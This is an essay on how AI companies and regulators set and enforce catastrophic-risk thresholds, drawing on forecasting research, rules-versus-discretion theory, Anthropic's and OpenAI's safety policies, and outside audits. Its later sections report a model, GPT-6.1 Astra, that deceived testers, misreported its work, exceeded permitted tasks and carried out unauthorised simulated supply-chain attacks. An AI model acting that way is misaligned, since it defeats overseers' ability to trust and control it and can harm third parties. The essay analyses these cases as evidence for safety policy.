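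The record of formulas since 1928 gives a reason to combine evidence by a fixed rule, because much of their advantage over experts came from consistency, which is possible without a past disaster to learn from. The record doesn't show that a formula could predict AI catastrophes better than experts can.

Kahneman and Klein also agreed on a structured way to use judgement, called a "premortem". People imagine that their plan has already ended in disaster, and each spends two minutes writing down why. They then read out their reasons, starting with the leader. An AI company could do this before a release to find routes to harm that were missing from its risk model. The method also gives people a reason to mention doubts they have kept to themselves.

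### Forecasters and experts on extinction

Tetlock later found that some people are much better than others at predicting political and economic events months to about a year ahead. He called the best of them superforecasters. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which he helped found, brought 89 superforecasters together with 80 experts on various dangers for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They gave probabilities, explained them, and spent months trying to persuade one another.

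The median expert on AI put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The experts gave a 12% chance to a disaster that killed at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and the superforecasters gave it about 2%. Months of argument did little to bring the groups' estimates closer. If people decided to accept a 1% risk of extinction from AI as a whole, the experts' estimate would be over the limit and the superforecasters' would be well under it.

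The superforecasters had a record of accuracy, but on questions that were settled fairly quickly. The experts knew the subject better, but people who already fear AI are more likely to choose a career studying its dangers. Neither group had ever received feedback on a forecast of extinction.

Events have since settled some of the tournament's shorter-term questions. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. The median expert had given this an 8.6% chance by 2025, and the median superforecaster 2.3%. Both groups underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters more than experts. This weakens the case for preferring the superforecasters' lower estimate of extinction risk, since someone who expects slow progress will probably also expect less danger by 2100. But the institute found no clear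 relationship between people's accuracy on the settled questions and their estimates of extinction risk.

The institute's newer panel may be underestimating AI progress, as the forecasters in its epidemic study did with the virology test. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, defined artificial general intelligence as AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. Assuming it does arrive by then, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. In another 2026 publication, the institute said recent benchmark results suggested that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

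A model can pass a test and still be unable to do a person's whole job, so good benchmark scores don't prove that the date of 2050 is too late. But when experts repeatedly err in the same direction, a company has reason to test more often than they think necessary and to leave a wider safety margin. It can't safely correct their forecasts by a fixed amount, because experts who have been surprised several times may already have adjusted them.

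### Weighting experts by accuracy

When experts disagree this much, an average gives the same weight to careful and careless ones. In *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), the mathematician Roger Cooke described his method for weighting experts by their performance. Scientists have used it to study nuclear accidents, volcanoes and melting ice sheets, where data are scarce.

Besides the questions of real interest, each expert answers perhaps 10 or 20 "seed" questions from the same field, whose answers the organiser knows or soon will. The expert gives three numbers for each: a low one that the true answer has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle one that it is equally likely to fall above or below, and a high one that it has a 5% chance of exceeding. If an expert is well calibrated, then out of 20 true answers, about one should fall below the low number, nine between the low and middle numbers,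 nine between the middle and high numbers, and one above the high number.

Cooke's calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, miss the expected pattern by at least as much as the expert being scored. Suppose that two correct answers fall below Anna's ranges, two fall above them, and eight fall in each middle part. Her score is about 0.62, so chance could easily explain her results. For Ben, five correct answers fall below his ranges, four fall above them, and six and five fall in the middle parts. His score is about 0.0009 because his ranges are far too narrow.

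The method also gives each expert an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges, so that nobody can do well just by giving very wide ranges. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if calibration falls below a cutoff. Even if Ben's information score is twice Anna's, her weight is more than 300 times his. Cooke and Abigail Colson checked 33 studies by holding back some of the seed questions, and found that these weights usually gave better predictions than a simple average.

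An AI company could use the method for some of the numbers in its risk model. For the share of beginners who can grow a dangerous agent with a model's help, the seeds could be the unpublished results of similar laboratory trials. Seeds are much harder to find for the number of groups that will attempt an attack, and nobody has good ones for human extinction. Somebody must also judge how closely the seeds resemble the real question, because Anna's score on laboratory trials would be a weak reason to prefer her view of terrorists' plans.

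### Rough numbers

The blogger Scott Alexander argues in *If It's Worth Doing, It's Worth Doing With Made-Up Statistics* (2013) that people should sometimes write down probabilities nobody can measure, because rough guesses in the right formula can give a better answer than intuition alone. He says people who decide without numbers still have to weigh the same considerations, and often do it badly. He had recently worked out figures that made living in North Korea 37% as good as living in a rich country, though he didn't believe they were objectively correct.

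A well-known problem about breast cancer screening illustrates this. Suppose 1% of the women tested have cancer, the test detects 80% of cancers, and it gives a false alarm for 9.6% of healthy women. The chance that a woman with a positive result has cancer is

(0.01 × 0.8) / (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.096) = 7.8%

In work published in 1982, the physician David Eddy gave doctors a problem like this, and most answered about 75%. Someone who doesn't know the true figures might guess 2%, 90% and 15%, and the formula would then give 11%. One of those guesses is double the true value and another is more than one and a half times the true value, but the result is still far closer to the correct answer than the doctors' intuitive estimates.

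The risk model for biological attacks could give a similar benefit. An AI model that helps 15% of beginners might alarm someone who thinks only about the laboratory step, and writing down the other steps would remind her how many plots fail there. A colleague would also find more to challenge in a number than in a word like "unlikely", the lowest answer in the survey of Anthropic's staff.

Critics worry mainly about false precision. People who read "0.3%" may assume that somebody measured it, and the figure can circulate long after everyone has forgotten it was a guess, as happened with the one-in-a-million standard. A written number also influences later estimates. Kahneman and Klein describe an experiment in which one group is asked whether the average price of German cars is above or below $100,000, and another is asked the same about $30,000. When both groups then estimate the average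 price, their estimates can differ by about $35,000, half the gap between the starting figures. If an executive opens a meeting by suggesting 0.3%, the others may likewise give estimates close to it.

These are good reasons to handle rough numbers carefully. A company can collect each person's estimate before the group discusses the question, report a range such as 0.1% to 1%, and record which inputs are guesses. If the decision is the same across the range, the estimate is precise enough. In the screening problem, anyone deciding whether to order a second test will probably make the same choice at 8% as at 11%. If the range includes the threshold, the calculation doesn't settle the decision, and the company should say so rather than quote the middle figure.

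A formula can also make a guess worse if it leaves out something the person guessing had considered intuitively. An experienced security officer may sense that a model is dangerous because it behaves oddly, but a five-step table has no row for that. When her judgement and the calculation disagree, she should check whether the table omits something relevant before deciding which to trust.

### Estimating a risk and accepting it

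All these findings concern predictions that could be checked against what happened. A common way to score such predictions is the Brier score, which squares the difference between the probability given and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower scores are better. On the question about the mathematical olympiad, the median expert scored (1 − 0.086)<sup>2</sup>, or about 0.84, and the median superforecaster about 0.95. An answer of 50% would have scored 0.25.

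No such score exists for the decision to accept a 0.1% risk. If a model with that risk is released and causes no disaster, the limit may still have been too lax, and a disaster wouldn't prove the limit wrong, because it allows a small chance of one. Research on prediction therefore can't show that a formula chooses the acceptable level better than a person does, or that a superforecaster chooses it better than a nurse. A high weight under Cooke's method justifies giving an expert more say in estimating the danger, but not in deciding how much danger to accept.

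The evidence on consistency does apply to AI safety thresholds, because a fixed rule would stop a committee from making different decisions about identical risks.

Dawes describes a case in which people separated the two kinds of question. In 1974 the police in Denver wanted a new bullet that was better at stopping an attacker from shooting back, and civil liberties groups objected that it would cause worse injuries. Each side found ballistics experts to support it. The researchers Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked the policymakers what a bullet should achieve, and they said it should stop an attacker, avoid serious injury and protect bystanders. The ballistics experts then rated each bullet against these aims, without being asked which one the city should buy.

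The policymakers couldn't agree on how much each aim mattered, so Hammond and Adelman suggested equal weights. The bullet chosen this way stopped attackers better than the old one and was less likely to cause serious injury than either the old one or the one the police had proposed. The city council and the other parties accepted it. Later shootings could have shown whether the experts had misjudged the injuries, but not whether each aim deserved a third of the weight.

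## Does judgement hold when the decision-maker gains by going ahead?

Denver's city council had no revenue at stake when it chose a bullet. The executives of an AI company often have to decide whether their own model is safe enough to sell, and with each month of delay they can lose customers and fall behind competitors. They could trust themselves to judge well when the decision comes, or commit the company beforehand to a fixed threshold and a fixed response.

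### Rules against discretion

Self-interest is the obvious reason to commit early, but in "Rules Rather than Discretion" (1977) the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave another that applies even to an honest, well-informed decision-maker. In one of their examples, a government wants nobody to build houses on a flood plain and would rather not pay for dams. Builders know that once the houses are there, the government's best option will be to build dams, so they build the houses and the government then builds the dams. The government chose the best option it had at the time, but the country would have been better off if a law had banned the houses.

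The same thing can happen inside an AI company. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model will earn 100 if it launches on time, and that its safeguards cost 5 if the product team starts on them early. If the safeguards aren't ready, the executives can delay the launch, which cuts earnings to 40, or launch anyway, which earns 100 but does an expected 50 of harm to other people. Executives who count that harm in full will still launch, because 100 − 50 is more than 40. The product team can foresee this, so if it cares only about earnings, it will skip the safeguards to save 5, and earnings minus expected harm will be 50.

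Now suppose the company has bound itself to delay any launch without safeguards. The team has to choose between 40 and 95, so it builds the safeguards, and the overall result is 95. Had the safeguards been missing on launch day, the rule would have forced the company to take the worse of two bad options. The company never faced that choice because everyone believed it would follow the rule.

Anthropic says one of its own policy's past successes was to act as a "forcing function" for safety work that can conflict with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities".

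Kydland and Prescott recommended simple rules, so that everybody notices when a policymaker breaks one. They also wanted rules to be slow to change except in emergencies, and suggested a two-year delay before a new rule takes effect. If the executives in the example could cancel the rule on launch day, the product team would have no reason to believe in it.

In *Playing by the Rules* (1991), the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer thought that people who follow rules give up the best result in unusual cases. For example, a restaurant might ban dogs because they tend to annoy customers. The ban keeps out a quiet dog and does nothing about other nuisances. A waiter who lets in the quiet dog serves the ban's purpose better, but he has stopped following the rule. Schauer thought that in return for giving up the best result in such cases, people who follow rules become more predictable, save time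 and limit the damage that poor decision-makers can do.

Whether a capability threshold is better than judgement depends on who would be judging. Suppose the threshold gives the wrong answer for eight models in 100. If a company's executives would be wrong about only five, they should use their judgement. But if the prospect of revenue raises their errors to 15, the threshold is better. The executives are badly placed to tell how often they would be wrong, because people who reason in their own favour seldom notice it.

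Schauer also saw rules as a way of allocating power, because whoever writes a rule takes some power away from whoever decides later. A company that can rewrite its own rule whenever it likes has kept that power.

### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic made a commitment of this sort in 2023 and withdrew it in February 2026, in version 3.0 of its policy. In the May 2025 version, Anthropic still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards would keep the risk below acceptable levels. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the company had promised to pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability.

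| | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards lag | Anthropic will not train or deploy the model | No promise to pause alone |
| When a model crosses a threshold | Anthropic applies a prescribed AI Safety Level | Developers should make a strong argument that the model is safe |
| Rivals' behaviour | Makes no difference | Anthropic will keep to its industry-wide recommendations where it is confident that rivals do too |
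| Future safeguards | Anthropic must specify them before it trains or deploys a model that needs them | Public goals, which Anthropic may change and will grade itself on |
| Overall risk | "Acceptable", with no figure | A report every three to six months on whether the benefits justify the risk |

The old terms already left a good deal to judgement. Anthropic never said what level of risk was acceptable. A model that could replace an entry-level researcher would have required an "affirmative case", a written argument that Anthropic had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing aims of its own. But if Anthropic couldn't meet its own standard, it had to stop.

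Anthropic's main reason for the change was competition. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research, and the world could end up less safe. Anthropic said this hadn't happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for. Semafor reports that an executive told *TIME* it made no sense to make "unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead".

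Anthropic also said that it couldn't yet specify in detail which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold, or which safeguards would then be enough. This is a fair point, since the tests for Claude Opus 4.6 had left its position unclear on two thresholds. Under the old policy, Anthropic was to assume that a model had crossed a threshold if the evidence was unclear. That is easy to do when it means adding classifiers to one model, but very hard when the evidence is unclear for most new models and the required safeguards may take years to develop.

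The argument about rivals is harder to assess. A lone pause could well do more harm than good but, as with marginal risk, every developer can make the same argument at once, including the least careful one. The new terms also weaken the effect that Kydland and Prescott described, because Anthropic's staff now know that late safeguards needn't stop a model while rivals are moving ahead.

A promise that depends on rivals has a further weakness. If two companies each promise to pause when the other does, both can keep their promises without ever pausing. For both to pause, they need somebody who can check on both and start their pauses at the same time.

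### Does a policy of strong arguments bind anyone?

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thinks the new policy binds nobody, because Anthropic promises to make a good argument for safety but decides for itself what counts as one. He says that a company can always convince itself if it matters enough, and that the old levels were meant to constrain Anthropic, or at least to make it admit that it had broken its word. He accepts that nobody yet knows where all the red lines should be, but thinks it is a bad sign if a company can't name any. He also says Anthropic has dropped the arrangements meant to keep it able to pause in practice.

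He also says that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions. Its defenders dispute how much it had promised. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post whose author takes "significant responsibility" for the change, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might withdraw key commitments if other developers weren't making similar ones. The author concedes that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was "binding [itself] to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

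A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes an earlier description of such policies, which said developers would delay "if needed" until their safeguards were ready. The commenter thinks it would be odd to assume an unspoken exception for when rivals weren't delaying. Most readers would probably have understood the description the same way.

Both sides are partly right. By Kydland and Prescott's standard, the old pledge was never a real commitment, because Anthropic could withdraw it without anyone else's consent, and did. But it still made going ahead harder. To release a model without the promised safeguards, Anthropic would have had to break its word or rewrite the policy in public, and the criticism it received when it did rewrite the policy showed that the pledge had some force. Under the new terms, Anthropic could release the same model and offer a long, sincere argument for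 doing so, and outsiders would have to show that the argument was bad.

The new terms give some reason to expect restraint, but none of them would stop a release that everyone at the top of the company wanted. According to thezvi, large advances in capability need approval from the chief executive, the board and other senior overseers, and Anthropic would still hold itself to strict safety standards while it was in the lead. Anthropic says it will try not to weaken its published goals merely because it has failed to meet them. It also kept an appendix of commitments related to competitors in version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026.

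Anthropic itself admits that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's. It concludes that third parties should ultimately decide which developers have to argue that their systems are safe and which arguments are adequate.

### OpenAI's adjustment clause

OpenAI dealt with rivals in its *Preparedness Framework* of 2025 by stating in advance when it might relax. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, and OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" this, then OpenAI may adjust its own requirements for that danger. It sets itself three conditions:

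- the change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- OpenAI must acknowledge the change publicly
- its safeguards must remain more protective than the rival's, and it must share information to prove this.

This is better than an open-ended appeal to competition, because outsiders would know that OpenAI had relaxed its safeguards and could check its reasons. But the protection depends heavily on the first condition. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of dangerous requests and a rival's stop 60%. The last condition alone would let OpenAI drop to 61%. If attackers can already get what they want from the rival, OpenAI can argue that its own lower standard adds little risk. So the weaker the rival's safeguards are, the easier the first condition is to meet.

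OpenAI also decides for itself whether it has met the conditions. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends safeguards. Senior management accepts or rejects its recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decision. None of these people is independent of the company whose revenue is at stake, although board members may be less involved in the race than managers are.

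The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says the new framework is better organised than the old one but "isn't much of a commitment", because it generally doesn't state how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. OpenAI's phrase "sufficiently minimize" could mean being 60% sure or 99% sure, and a company that had to be 99% sure would delay many more models.

OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. It was still rewriting the document in August 2026, after announcing that Astra might already have reached that level, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI presented the rewrite as part of a general tightening, and it was adding safeguards at the time. Even so, a company that revises its rules while a model is crossing them knows which of its products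 the new rules will affect.

### Two delays

Since then, OpenAI and Anthropic have each held back when no published threshold required it. These cases are the best evidence that discretion can work.

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive in internal tests than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also went beyond its permitted tasks without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

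Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* explains that the new model was less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up when a task got hard. OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against the risk that the model would do something unsafe or unauthorised. The 2025 framework sets no limit on how often a model may exceed its instructions, so OpenAI's staff had to judge how much was too much. They paused the release, even though the company had already scheduled it.

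But OpenAI also had commercial reasons to wait. A model that misreports its work is a bad product, and paying customers would be the first to suffer. OpenAI was under unusual scrutiny too. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI had just told the *New York Times* that its agents had targeted the websites of two US government bodies. OpenAI could also keep most of its investment, since it planned to build later GPT-6 models on the same base and train them with rewards for the right behaviour.

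A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that OpenAI puts safety first and that it holds back only when this also suits its business. If the first kind of company would shelve such a model 90% of the time and the second kind 60% of the time, the news should raise the observer's confidence in OpenAI only from 50% to 60%:

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6

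If shelving the model had clearly been bad for business, and the second kind of company would have done it only 10% of the time, the news that it was shelved would have raised confidence to 90%. A model that customers loved and that endangered only other people would be a better test.

Anthropic's training delay of at least six weeks comes somewhat closer to that. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company mainly wanted time to protect its next model from theft and to improve the model's alignment (how well its aims match those its developers intended). Amodei said that neither a security incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, six weeks would use up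 almost half of it. The announcement came less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut, when new shareholders might have preferred speed.

It had some benefits for Anthropic as well. Amodei writes that many of the company's thousands of recruits joined because of some responsible practice, and that other companies then became more interested in copying it. He calls this a "Race to the Top". If he is right, companies don't always gain by going ahead, and a reputation for restraint may be worth more than six weeks. But that reputation will protect the public only where restraint is visible and popular, because a company gets little credit for a precaution that is too technical or too secret to announce.

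The delay also seems to be in tension with Anthropic's argument in February that pausing alone could make the world less safe. Amodei could reply that a company can lose six weeks and remain among the leaders, whereas the old pledge might have required it to stop for years. That distinction is reasonable, but it means the case shows only that Anthropic will voluntarily give up weeks. We don't know whether it would give up its place among the leaders, which it had pledged to do if its safeguards weren't ready.

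Outsiders also see a skewed sample of these decisions, because companies have much more reason to announce a delay they are proud of than a decision to go ahead despite doubts. Two good decisions therefore can't show how often discretion fails, but they do show that a company can respond to a danger its written thresholds don't cover. A company could keep that flexibility and still be bound by its thresholds if it treated them as a minimum and used judgement only to add precautions.

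### Who has the authority to choose?

Even an executive with perfect judgement might have no right to decide how much risk people outside the company should bear. Koessler and colleagues call regulators "the most legitimate actors" to set risk thresholds. Setting a threshold means deciding how much a life is worth, how much future generations count and how cautious to be when the evidence is poor. A regulator acts under laws that elected representatives passed and can consult the public before deciding, as the NRC did about nuclear power.

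A regulator can be legitimate without being competent. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that it would need a great deal of expertise to check companies' risk estimates. A national regulator also answers to only some of the people at risk. A Kenyan citizen, for example, has no more say in an American agency's decision than in an American company's.

Governments have their own reasons to go ahead, such as tax revenue, jobs and fear of a foreign rival. Kydland and Prescott's argument was originally about governments. Handing a threshold to a regulator who can relax it for each new model would therefore move the problem without solving it. A legislature could do better by fixing the limit in law, so that changing it requires a public vote.

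Courts can also make a voluntary promise binding. Engadget reports that Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a state court to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight. He said Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, could join the request if he meant what he had said about slowing down. Such an order would take away OpenAI's power to change its mind, a power Anthropic kept under its old pledge.

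### The benzene case

The US Supreme Court considered how exact a regulator's justification for a limit must be in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980). Benzene is an industrial chemical that causes leukaemia. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration cut the limit on benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. It reasoned that nobody knew of a safe level for a chemical that causes cancer, so the limit should be as low as industry could manage.

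The Court struck down the new limit by five votes to four, though no opinion had a majority. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote in the leading opinion that a safe workplace needn't be free of all risk. The agency therefore had to find, rather than assume, that the existing benzene limit left workers with a significant risk and that the new limit would reduce it.

But Stevens denied that this requirement was "a mathematical straitjacket". He gave two examples. If a drink of chlorinated water had one chance in a billion of causing a fatal cancer, the risk clearly couldn't be significant. If regularly breathing petrol vapour had one chance in 1,000 of killing someone, a reasonable person might well consider that risk significant. The agency could choose a point between these figures, which differ by a factor of a million, and could use cautious assumptions as long as reputable scientists supported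 them.

So the Court required the agency to give reasons but let it use its judgement to set the exact number. In 1987 the agency readopted the limit of 1 part per million, this time with estimates of how many deaths it would prevent. The agency has since generally used a lifetime risk of one in 1,000, an example from a judicial opinion, as a working threshold for clearly significant risk.

Justice Thurgood Marshall, writing for the four dissenters, objected that the ruling left workers exposed while scientists looked for proof. Justice William Rehnquist, who supplied the fifth vote against the limit, thought Congress should have made the hard choice itself instead of passing it to the agency.

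Marshall's objection would be very serious for AI. There is no record of the most important harms, so a regulator that had to prove a significant risk before acting might have to wait for a disaster. A law could instead require the developer to show that its model is safe, as the United States does for new drugs. The benzene ruling wouldn't prevent this, because it interpreted one statute about workplaces. The ruling is more useful for showing that a regulator can owe the public a reasoned finding without having to derive the number.

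### Outside evaluators and auditors

Outsiders with no power over a company's decision can still improve it, because they can test the evidence without sharing the company's interest in the answer. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, and Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* describes the results. In simulations, Astra carried out an unauthorised supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software the target relies on, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

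OpenAI's own tests of unauthorised attacks, described earlier, had found the opposite, with Astra behaving much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. The two sets of tests used different situations, so both results may be accurate. The institute ran its tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and noted that Astra may have behaved differently if it realised it was in a simulation. But someone who had read only OpenAI's results would have been much more confident that Astra respected limits. The institute also found cases where Astra reasoned that an action was out of bounds but went ahead because it seemed harmless or nobody had expressly forbidden it.

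Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to admit embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access like an employee's. These evaluators could see doubts and discarded results that never reach a published report, which would help because outsiders hear mainly about the good decisions. According to thezvi, neither company has given them the full access it promised, partly to protect its intellectual property.

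He also worries that audits will not constrain companies. A careless company could write a risk report that satisfied the law and changed nothing about how it operates. Anthropic already has one document for complying with California's SB 53 and a separate policy for making its own decisions. An auditor who checked only the legal document might learn little about how the company makes decisions.

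Who pays the auditor matters as well. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution, and these auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In an experiment described in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to a randomly chosen group of factories, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of the readings. These auditors reported far fewer false passes, and the factories cut their pollution.

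Lawmakers could pay for AI audits the same way, with a levy on developers. The results would be harder to recheck, because two competent teams can measure the same chimney and get nearly the same figure, but two teams testing a model may disagree about whether it gives novices "meaningful" help. The auditors in Gujarat also had a legal limit to compare their readings with. An AI auditor who has only the company's own standard can report whether the company met it, but has no authority to say that the standard should have been stricter.
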